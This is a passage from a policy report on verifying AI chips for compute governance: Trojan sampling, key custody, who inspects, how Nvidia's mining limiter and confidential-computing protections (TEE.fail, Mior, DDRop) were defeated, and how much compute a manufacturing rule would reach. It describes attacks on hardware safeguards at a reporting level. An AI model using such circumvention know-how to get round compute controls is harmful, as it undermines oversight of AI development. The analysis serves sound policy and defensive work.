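The number of chips that need testing hardly depends on the size of the batch, so checking a batch of a million takes almost no more laboratory work than checking a batch of 10,000. The formula assumes a very large batch, but the exact figure for 10,000 chips with 1% bad is 294, only five fewer than the formula gives.

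The time each chip takes matters far more. At one day per die for a single layer, 299 dies would occupy one microscope for about ten months, or ten microscopes for a month. A sample of 2,995 would occupy one microscope for more than eight years. The loss of the chips is a smaller problem. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, destroying 299 would cost about $9 million, compared with $30 billion for the value of a production run of a million.

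The formula also works only if the selection is random. A factory that chose the samples could hand over only good chips, and no sample size would reveal the bad ones. The factory should give the inspector a complete list of serial numbers for the finished batch. The inspector would then draw numbers from it at random and collect those chips before anyone could exchange them.

The number of samples needed also depends on how the attacker works. Altering a mask changes every chip printed with it, so one sample from that mask would be enough. To alter only some of the chips, a factory would normally need a second set of masks and separate wafers to run through them. Inspectors would be more likely to catch this if they kept track of masks and took one die from each of many wafers, rather than all their samples from a few.

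Missed detections increase the number of chips the laboratory must sample. If each bad chip contained one altered cell and the laboratory had a 70% chance of spotting it, roughly the overall rate in the 28 nm test, the required sample would rise from 299 chips to 427. This calculation assumes that misses occur at random. A larger sample would not help if the attacker used a swap that the microscope cannot see, because the swap would be invisible in every chip.

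### Keys and custody

A clean sample gives confidence in a batch, but the inspector destroys the sampled chips, so the chips in use are not the ones inspected. Huang calls this the gap between the time of check and the time of use. To connect the sample to a chip in a data centre, the regulator needs each chip to have an identity that is hard to copy and a record of where it has been.

The safest time to create the chip's key pair is during final testing. The chip generates the pair and releases only the public key, which the test machine sends to the registry with the serial number. The chip then burns a fuse that disables test mode and prevents anyone from replacing the key.

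Someone the regulator trusts has to watch the keys being generated, because no one can tell from a public key what generated it. A dishonest factory could create a thousand key pairs on a laptop, register them and later load them into chips without the safety feature. Those chips would still answer every challenge correctly.

If the test machine creates the keys instead, a copy may survive. Caliptra reduces this risk by letting a later owner add random data to the secret from which the chip derives some of its keys. This protects an honest owner against a leak at the factory, but it helps a regulator less because the owner may be the one with the copy.

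A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same design instead of storing it permanently, so there is no stored key to read when the power is off. When an ordinary memory circuit powers on, for instance, each cell settles at 0 or 1 before anyone writes to it, and most cells settle the same way each time. The chip corrects the few that vary and turns the pattern into a key.

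Despite its name, a physically unclonable function (PUF) can sometimes be cloned. In 2013, researchers in Berlin used a focused ion beam to make one chip reproduce another's start-up pattern. A PUF also needs a trustworthy first registration, just as a stored key does. After that, it can show that a chip is the one that was registered, but not that the chip is free of Trojans, because a chip with a Trojan has manufacturing differences too.

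Inspectors can support the registry by accounting for every die. Suppose a foundry processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, or 60,000 in total. If testing rejects 20,000 and the laboratory takes 299, 39,701 chips should be registered. The inspectors would also have to see the rejects destroyed, because some might work well enough to use. The registry would have to cancel the keys of any chips the laboratory sampled.

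After that, the chips need supervision until they reach the data centre. Sealed crates and signed handovers can show whether anyone had a chance to swap the chips, and a challenge on arrival can confirm that the expected keys are present. The Pentagon's expert panel put packaging, testing and configuration among the riskiest stages, so supervision should begin before the chip is complete.

### Who could do the checking

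| Verifier | What it already has | Why others might doubt the result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Code, layout and test results | It sells the chip and may train models on it |
| Foundry | Masks, wafers and production records | It would be checking its own work for a customer |
| Independent laboratory | Microscopes and no stake in sales | It depends on files from both companies and on whoever pays it |
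| Rival state | Its own experts and a strong reason to look for faults | It might copy the design or make a false accusation |

The imaging studies mostly address tampering by a dishonest foundry. Dorschel and colleagues, for example, assume that the design is free of Trojans when it leaves the designer. A designer has good reason to check the finished chips itself, since a Trojan added by the foundry would harm the designer's customers.

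Under a safety rule, the threat may instead come from the designer. A company that dislikes the usage meter could build a hidden way around it into the design it sends to the foundry. The finished chip would then match the layout, so imaging could not expose the bypass. Finding it would depend on how well someone outside the company had reviewed the design.

Under a domestic rule, an independent laboratory could review the design and examine sample chips, while a government inspector chose the samples and watched the keys being installed. The laboratory would need access to the whole layout, including the parts unrelated to safety. Rival states would probably not accept each other's laboratories. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that all parties monitor the supply chain for guarantee processors until each is satisfied.

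### Trade secrets and the inspector's own tools

An inspector who can confirm that a chip matches its layout can also learn how to copy it. The designer's circuits and the foundry's methods are both valuable. Levi and Aeppli found that their X-ray images revealed a good deal about how different companies manufacture chips.

A laboratory may not need the complete layout file. The public data from the Bochum test includes only a reduced version, and Dorschel and colleagues compared cells using only their labels, positions and vias. A foundry could supply those details without disclosing the full structure of each cell. But cell positions still reveal part of the designer's work, and the microscope images reveal more.

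Another option is to keep the images from the inspector. A computer in a sealed room could compare them with the layout and report only whether they matched and where they differed. Arms-control researchers have developed a similar arrangement, called an information barrier, for confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. However, the inspector would have to trust the computer, and the company would want to be sure it leaked nothing.

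The Bochum experiment suggests a practical way to test such a system. Before an inspection, the inspector could secretly make a few changes to the copy of the layout that the computer uses. If the computer failed to report them, the inspector would know that the microscope, the software or the operator was unreliable. The inspector could repeat this test at every inspection without making any altered chips. The test would not reveal a computer programmed to ignore one particular Trojan, because the inspector would not know which change to try.

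Rival inspectors could reduce that risk by each using their own microscope and software. Each side could examine part of the same die, with some overlap so that they could compare results. Puschner and colleagues published their code and images, so both sides could start with tools that outsiders have already tested. A Trojan's maker would then have to evade detection by two systems, including one built by people looking for the Trojan.

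## How built-in restrictions have held up in commercial products

Inspectors may be able to confirm that a chip left the factory with a sound safety feature, but the owner then has the chip for years. Companies have already sold processors with speed limits, features locked until payment, usage meters and remote attestation. How well these restrictions have held up gives some idea of how long a required safety feature would last.

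### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, gamers were competing for Nvidia's graphics cards with people who used them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia gave its new RTX 3060 card drivers that recognised Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed, as Wuebbling announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021). Nvidia offered miners a separate line of processors with no display outputs.

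An Nvidia spokesman said the RTX 3060's crypto mining limiter was more than a driver setting and that a "secure handshake" between driver, firmware and silicon would prevent its removal, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. The card went on sale on 25 February. In March, Nvidia itself released a developer driver that lifted the limit in some configurations, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported. The company said it had included internal code by mistake, and withdrew the driver.

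In May Nvidia extended a revised limiter, Lite Hash Rate, to newly made cards of other models. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, these cards would not work with drivers older than a set version, so owners could not go back to an unrestricted driver. NiceHash, a mining software company, then defeated the limiter in stages.

| Date | Event | Mining speed, as a share of the unrestricted speed |
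|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia launches the limiter on the RTX 3060 | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases the wrong driver | 100% in some configurations |
| May 2021 | Nvidia introduces the revised limiter | About 50% |
| August 2021 | NiceHash partly unlocks it | About 70% |
| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash fully unlocks most models | 100% |
| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash mostly unlocks the two models with a third version | About 90% |
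| October 2022 | A new Nvidia driver drops the limiter | 100% |

It took only about three months to partly remove the revised limiter, and almost a year to remove it completely. Before the complete removal, some programs mined a second currency with the capacity that was still locked, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. The unlock dates come from The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) and two TechPowerUp reports, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* and *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

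Nvidia also had trouble keeping the limiter's details secret. In early 2022 the hacking group LAPSUS$ stole about a terabyte of Nvidia's data, including source code for drivers and firmware, and threatened to publish a way around the limiter, TechPowerUp reported. The limiter lost its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining (PC Gamer, *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*). Nvidia removed it in a driver released the following month (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs*, 2022).

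A licence check on an AI chip could be sturdier than the mining limiter. Petrie argues that it is probably simpler to build, because the chip only has to check a signature and count, rather than tell one kind of work from another. But Nvidia's accidental release didn't depend on how well the limiter recognised mining, and a company that signs the wrong firmware could disable the licence check on every chip in the same way.

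### Intel On Demand

Intel came closer to a licence check. It built accelerators into its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors, and sold some processors with them locked. Accelerators are circuits for particular jobs, such as moving data or balancing network traffic. Intel's description of the service, called Intel On Demand, says customers could unlock these circuits by buying a one-time licence, during manufacture or later, or by paying for metered use.

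Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* describes how customers unlocked functions on Intel processors. Each processor had a protected serial number. The customer downloaded an activation key and loaded it through the server's management software, and the processor checked the licence before it unlocked the function.

The meter resembled those in the governance proposals. Intel's technical documents describe a main counter, which only went up and recorded how long the processor had been on, and others for individual features. By default they counted in seconds, so a 32-bit counter would take 136 years to run out, too long for an owner to wait for it to return to zero. The processor could also sign a fingerprint of the readings so that someone elsewhere could check them. Because the meter recorded time, it would give only an upper bound on the amount of computation, much like a count of clock cycles.

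Intel appears to have given up on the scheme for commercial reasons. Tom's Hardware reports in *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* that customers objected to paying again for circuits in processors they had already bought, and it doubts that the scheme ever took off. Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025, and its newer Xeon 6 processors do not offer the feature, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*.

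Intel On Demand is good evidence that a manufacturer can build licences, a meter and remote attestation into a data-centre processor and sell it through ordinary server makers. It does little to show that the lock was strong, because few people had much reason to break it when the processor still worked without a licence. People would try much harder to break the lock on an AI chip that did nothing without a licence. Intel could also drop a feature its customers disliked, but a chip designer required to include the feature as a condition of manufacture could not.

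### Confidential computing on AI chips

Confidential computing protects data from whoever runs the machine. A hospital could rent AI chips from a cloud company, for example, and analyse patient records without letting the company's staff read them. Before sending the records, the hospital would ask for remote attestation that the chips were genuine and in their protected mode.

Nvidia's H100 already has several of the parts a safety rule would need. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip's fuses during manufacture and that only one security processor on the chip can read it. The chip also checks its firmware's signature at start-up and signs attestation reports with a key derived from its built-in identity.

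Much of this design is secret, so Gu and colleagues, of IBM and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct it from patents, public driver code and intercepted messages. They reported their security findings to Nvidia. They also stress that the AI chip cannot protect the work on its own. The customer's software runs on the server's main processor, inside a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and the AI chip's protection fails if the virtual machine's does.

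*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 also did not protect its high-bandwidth memory or its NVLink connections, the fast links between chips. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for both.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much this protection slows a server with eight B200 chips by running the same work with the protected mode on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed when running trained models, although standard software settings could raise the loss to 30–40%. When training on all eight chips, the protection reduced speed by 10–13%, because the chips had to encrypt the results they constantly exchanged. That is at least twice the 5% loss that Petrie and Aarne guessed developers would accept to satisfy regulations. The test did not check whether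 the protections were secure.

Protected mode can also interfere with metering. Asad and Grunseid found that it disables detailed profiling and restricts fine timing to keep them from leaking information about the workload. A regulator's meter would probably need its own protected route to the chip's counters.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation extends confidential computing to a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. StorageReview (2026) describes it as the first rack-scale system to encrypt traffic on every internal connection. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other cloud providers as adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. Frontier training needs many such racks, so a rule about training would also have to cover the connections between racks.

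### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have repeatedly defeated the protections on which this arrangement depends.

| Finding | What failed | Access the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | The secrecy of signing keys, and so the reliability of attestation, on systems using Intel, AMD and Nvidia protections | Physical access and control of the operating system |
| Diverted connections, July 2026 | The assurance that data goes to the machine that passed attestation | A compromised machine to receive the data |
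| Mior, September 2026 | The privacy and integrity of AMD's protected virtual machines, and their attestation | Control of the host's software |
| DDRop, September 2026 | The integrity of protected memory on Intel and AMD systems | Physical access and control of the server |

The TEE.fail attack required equipment costing less than $1,000, according to Daily Security Review's *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs*. It takes three minutes according to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, and about 15 minutes according to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The post also says that the researchers' forged report for an Intel system passed at Intel's highest trust level, and that Intel can't fix the weakness with an update to processors already sold.

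Intel (2025) replied that its protections still do not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position and planned no countermeasures, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

TEE.fail extracted its keys from the server's main processor. It showed that a genuine AI chip can pass attestation while the work runs without the promised protection, but not that anyone has read the key in an Nvidia chip's fuses. This undermines claims about what the chip is computing more than it undermines a location check, which needs only the AI chip's own key. The findings about Intel and AMD processors may not apply to the Rubin rack, which uses Nvidia's own main processors, but that doesn't mean Nvidia's are stronger.

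Two of the 2026 findings required no added server hardware. The XCA research project's *Mior* (2026) broke AMD's protection with software alone. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tried seven ways of tying attestation to a connection, and none prevented diversion to another machine. The protocol checks which software is running but not where the server is, so an inspector relying on it could approve one machine and unknowingly exchange data with another. DDRop, covered in The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), required physical access, as TEE.fail had almost a year earlier.

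### When the owner is the attacker

Intel's and AMD's position makes sense for many cloud customers, because the cloud company guards its buildings and a dishonest technician has little time alone with a server. Those protections don't help enforce a rule that limits the chip's owner. The owner controls the building, can work on the chip for as long as it likes, and may employ the people who would otherwise report an attack.

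The H100's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package, partly because, as Gu and colleagues note, opening it would probably destroy the chip. That risk deters someone who wants the data on one particular chip. But a company with 10,000 identical chips could ruin 20 while learning how to defeat the protections on the rest, and lose only 0.2% of its stock.

The reward for defeating a restriction also grows with the number of chips. If an attack needed $1,000 of equipment for every server of eight chips, the equipment for 10,000 chips would cost $1.25 million, about 0.4% of the chips' value at $30,000 each. Labour and research would add to this, but an owner could spend many times as much and still find it worthwhile. Commercial protections can be useful without withstanding an attack on that scale. Nvidia's limiter only had to make gaming cards less attractive to miners for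 a while, and a failure of Intel On Demand would have cost Intel some licence fees.

O'Gara and colleagues want hardware that can withstand well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Ansari distinguishes between commercial companies, well-funded private groups and states as potential attackers, and argues that the goal should be to make tampering evident rather than impossible, with inspections similar to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

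### Whether tamper evidence is enough

Tamper evidence is easier to build than tamper resistance because it only has to leave traces of an alteration, not prevent it or disable the chip. Inspectors can also examine a tamper-evident seal without destroying the chip.

Inspectors could catch a large operation by checking a small sample of chips. If an owner had altered 5,000 of 100,000 chips, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If inspectors missed half the broken seals in the sample, they would need to check 119 chips for the same chance of detection. An owner who altered only a few dozen chips would probably escape detection, but could not do much frontier training with them.

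But the seal has to be in the right place. TEE.fail did not require anyone to open the AI chip, so even a perfect seal on the chip would have stayed intact. A seal on the whole server would be more useful, but technicians would break it whenever they made repairs, and someone would have to witness the repairs and replace the seal. Mior would not break any seal. To counter software attacks, a regulator needs prompt updates, protection against reinstalling old versions, and a duty on the manufacturer to fix faults in chips it has already sold.

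Tamper evidence also depends on inspectors being able to find the chips. It suits a declared data centre in a country that admits inspectors, but not smuggled chips in an unknown building. The safety feature on a smuggled chip has to work without inspection, so it needs tamper resistance.

Another reply is that a rule can succeed by making circumvention expensive at scale, which is the aim of Petrie's firmware licensing. This is plausible where each chip needs separate laboratory work, but much less convincing for software. NiceHash had to solve the problem only once for each version of the limiter, and then unlocking another card cost almost nothing.

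A restriction that eventually fails can still be worth having. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new AI chips make older ones obsolete for frontier work in 2.7 to 3.9 years. A lock that held for a year, as the revised mining limiter nearly did, would cover roughly a quarter to a third of that period. That delay could help export controls by making smuggled chips considerably less valuable. But such a lock would be a poor basis for a promise that nobody will train a dangerous model, because one successful training run would break the promise.

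A manufacturing condition would therefore have to state which attackers the feature must resist, for how long, and what the manufacturer must do when someone defeats it. Petrie recommends that auditors and attack specialists with no ties to the chip makers test a licensing design before its release, since the makers may put low cost and their customers' convenience first. Those specialists would need full control of the server, plenty of time and spare chips to destroy, because an owner could have all three. A certificate based on the usual commercial assumptions would exclude attacks by the owner, which matter most here.

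## How much computing power a manufacturing condition would reach

Even if no owner could defeat the required safety feature, a manufacturing condition would miss every chip sold before it took effect and every chip made in a factory outside the law's reach. Market data give a rough idea of the size of both groups and how soon new chips would provide more computing power than the old ones.

### The existing stock

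Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The unit also understates how useful some chips are. Nvidia's H20, built for China, counts as only 0.15 H100e, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than the H100 at running trained models.

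By the end of 2025, the leading chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (H100e). Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million H100e to particular companies and attributed another 1.1 million to China, which leaves about 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

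This concentrated ownership would make the exempt chips easier to regulate, because a separate rule on use could cover most of them by binding five American companies. Most of the chips are also in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the computing power acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips China made itself.

The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant. If the stock grows at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. That would require sales of 30 million in one year, which is plausible because Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million in the third quarter.

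### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

Epoch reached its estimate by two routes. One starts with chips allegedly diverted from legitimate sales. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 of them, or 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90% of that computing power comes from two cases, one involving Super Micro and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres in Malaysia appear to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Epoch reduced the total because many allegations are unproven, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It guessed that investigators and reporters had found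 about a quarter of the trade, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. All else being equal, the low end of that range implies eight times as much smuggling as the high end.

The other method starts from the number of sellers in China. Epoch assumed there were 38 to 150 of them in 2024, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the first method. Averaging the two estimates produced a narrower range than either had alone. That range may be too narrow, because some of the same cases are used in both estimates.

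| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates agree partly because the later two borrow from the CNAS model. They can also change substantially when a new case emerges. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of the Super Micro indictment. Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't show which chips the servers contained.

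A manufacturing condition would cover smuggled chips made after it took effect, since they come from the same factories as legal ones. The hundreds of thousands already in China would stay exempt.

### China's own production

Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, produced 800,000 of them in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Because each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's current models, the 2026 output amounts to 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's.

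Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's chip output. Its 2025 chips relied partly on foreign memory and on dies from TSMC, and Epoch expects the stockpiles of these parts to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China's entire 2028 supply, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

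About half of the 2026 chips are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use no HBM. Huawei appears to have paired them with cheaper, slower memory that China can make in large quantities. An inspector who estimated chip production from HBM deliveries would therefore miss them, as would a rule that defined an AI chip by its HBM.

Other Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon, add roughly 200,000 H100e to the 700,000 that ChinaTalk attributes to Huawei since 2024. ChinaTalk puts all the computing power available to Chinese companies at about 2.8 million H100e:

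| Source | H100e (median) |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |

The rental figure is the least certain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power Chinese models would need for training and use, also came to about 2.8 million. If the table is roughly right, about two-thirds of the computing power that Chinese companies can use comes from foreign designers. A condition on those designers and their factories would apply to later chips of the same kinds.

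The remaining third could still support serious AI development. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100e and draws 170 megawatts. Epoch based this on satellite images of the cooling equipment, company statements and the efficiency of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, a leading developer, had about 103,000 H100e in total at the end of 2023, so this one site now has almost four-fifths of that. Epoch expects the site to hold 141,000 H100e by early 2028. Its current capacity is 7% of that of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

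### How quickly new chips would outweigh old ones

Suppose that a rule starts when the world has a stock S of computing power, that the stock grows by a factor g each year, and that every new chip complies. After n years the total is S × gⁿ, while the exempt part is still S. The exempt share is therefore

S / (S × gⁿ) = g⁻ⁿ.

With g = 2.5, the exempt share falls to 40% after one year, 16% after two, 6.4% after three and 2.6% after four. Epoch's figure of 2.5 is for growth in sales, but the stock eventually grows at the same rate if sales growth stays steady. In November 2026 Epoch put the past year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6, which lowers the four-year share to 2.2%. An earlier Epoch figure of 3.3, for growth since 2022, would lower it to 0.8%.

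Chips exempt from the rule could provide a lot of computing power even as a small share of the total. If the rule took effect at the end of 2026, about 50 million H100 equivalents (H100e) would be exempt, nearly 30 times what OpenAI used for everything at the end of 2025. Four years later, those chips would make up 2.6% of the total, but most would probably still work. As algorithms improve, the same chips could also train more capable models than they could when new.

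The assumption that every new chip complies is also too generous. If a fraction u of new computing power comes from factories outside the rule, the share without the feature is

u + (1 − u) × g⁻ⁿ.

Huawei and the other Chinese makers account for perhaps 4% of the computing power added in 2026. If that share stays constant, their chips lack the feature, and total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, then 6.5% of all computing power would lack the feature after four years, and the share would never fall below 4%. By the fourth year, new Chinese chips would make up more of that 6.5% than old exempt chips.

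Several other omissions matter:

- Buyers who knew the starting date could stock up beforehand, which would enlarge the exempt stock.
- Owners retire chips, which would shrink it. Epoch expects retirements to have little effect on the total because recent sales are so large.
- Epoch tracks only the biggest designers, and chips can take weeks or months to go into service after delivery.
- The rule might apply only to new designs, as California's microstamping law did.

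An exemption for existing designs could make the biggest difference to how much computing power the condition reaches. In older data, Epoch AI found that a generation of Nvidia chips typically took about four years from its introduction to fall below half of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips. If designers could keep selling designs already in production, a popular one launched just before the deadline might still provide close to half of that total four years later, compared with 2.6% for all exempt chips in the model.

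### What development time adds

The features also take time to design. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and about four more years for wide deployment, for a total of about five and a half to eight years. The deployment period fits the model well, since four years of 2.5-fold annual growth leaves only 2.6% of computing power exempt. But each year of development before the rule begins multiplies the exempt stock by 2.5, so a three-year wait multiplies it by 2.5³, or about 16.

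The table starts from 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. It also gives figures for much slower growth.

| Wait before the rule starts | Exempt stock at 2.5× growth a year | Exempt stock at 1.5× growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 79 million H100e | 61 million |
| 18 months | 198 million | 92 million |
| Three years | 781 million | 169 million |
| Four years | 1,950 million | 253 million |

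The largest figures assume that growth continues, but electricity supply may limit it. OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 needed about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, 781 million H100e would need around 850 gigawatts, well above the average electricity use of the United States. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, but even with that improvement, the same computing capacity would need nearly 160 gigawatts. Money may also limit growth, since Epoch AI puts spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year.

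If growth is slower, a delay does less harm, but the rule's coverage also expands more slowly. At 1.5-fold growth a year, the exempt share would still be 20% after four years and would take about nine years to fall to 2.6%.

The amount of computing power reached therefore depends heavily on which feature the government requires. Transformer notes that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, against perhaps six months for a location check in firmware. Many chips already sold could also receive the firmware update, so far fewer would lack the check. For features that must be in the silicon, a government could require protected keys and rollback protection first and add a meter or licence check to later designs. The early chips would lack the stronger features, but regulators could at least identify them.

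### Whether buyers would switch

Coverage could also shrink if customers avoided the required features by buying chips without them. The main test case is the dispute over alleged back doors in Nvidia's H20. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, it cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

In the post that compared kill switches with the Clipper chip, David Reber also wrote that a permanent control the owner can't remove is a single point of failure. He likened it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that Nvidia stresses that its location software cannot disable a chip.

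Later events don't show that buyers rejected the H20 out of fear. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in its second fiscal quarter, but that quarter ended before the summons, and the US government had restricted the chip in April. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power because of the pause in exports. The US lifted its restriction in July, and China then limited imports itself. Suspicion of the chip may have been one reason, but the Chinese government also wanted to build up its own industry, and the two motives are hard to separate.

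Later policy suggests that Beijing will accept some foreign chips on its own terms. In January 2026 it allowed three of China's largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Tang and Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describe reports that regulators required some buyers to also purchase Chinese chips under a "70:30" ratio and told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. They argue that each new layer of monitoring gives China another reason to rely on its own hardware.

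Individual buyers appear less worried than their government. Smuggled Nvidia servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, even though they come without official support. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented.

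Losing Chinese customers would barely change a manufacturing condition's coverage in the short term. China's legal purchases of foreign AI chips through 2025 totaled about 460,000 H100e, just over 2% of the world's stock, although export controls kept that figure low. Buyers elsewhere would have few alternatives. To take over a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 sales, Huawei would need to supply an extra 2.3 million H100e, more than two and a half times its entire output. Customers also couldn't avoid the feature by switching to AMD or Google, because a rule on the factories would cover those companies' chips too.

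Huawei's chips could become more attractive on price once the company can supply more of them. Epoch compares Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at an assumed $20,000. The B300 offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two are about equal in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some parts of running trained models. A customer who mainly wants to run models and dislikes an American licence check might accept the Huawei chip. If Chinese makers' share of new computing power rose from 4% to 10%, the share without the feature after four years would rise from 6.5% to about 12%.

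Supporters of verification expect the opposite effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that BIS must now choose between broad restrictions, which help Chinese competitors, and generous licensing, which helps smugglers, and that location verification would let it approve more exports at less risk. This argument is reasonable for countries such as Malaysia, where the main US concern is that chips will be sent on to China. But it relies on a prediction about how officials would behave, since better evidence of a chip's location would not oblige them to grant a licence.

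The argument is weaker for sales to China itself, where the concern is who uses the chips. The 2026 licences for H200 sales to China required inspections and customer checks, but no new feature in the chip. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would allow just under a million H200s, though Nvidia had reported no revenue from its first licences. Location checks would not address the objection to such sales in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which is that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

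Each prediction could be true of a different feature. A location check might persuade Washington to license more chips for South-East Asia without troubling many buyers there. A licence check that let American officials stop a foreign data centre would give those buyers a strong reason to want another supplier, even if Huawei could not yet serve them.

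## Treaty proposals that would halt unverified chip production

Buyers can avoid a required safety feature only if a factory outside the rule makes chips without it. Some proposed treaties would prevent this by covering China's factories as well as Taiwan's. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, published in November 2025. Its main purpose is to ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. To make the ban enforceable, it would also stop any factory from making AI chips unless inspectors could track them. Governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, according to the draft.

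### A halt wherever tracking is missing

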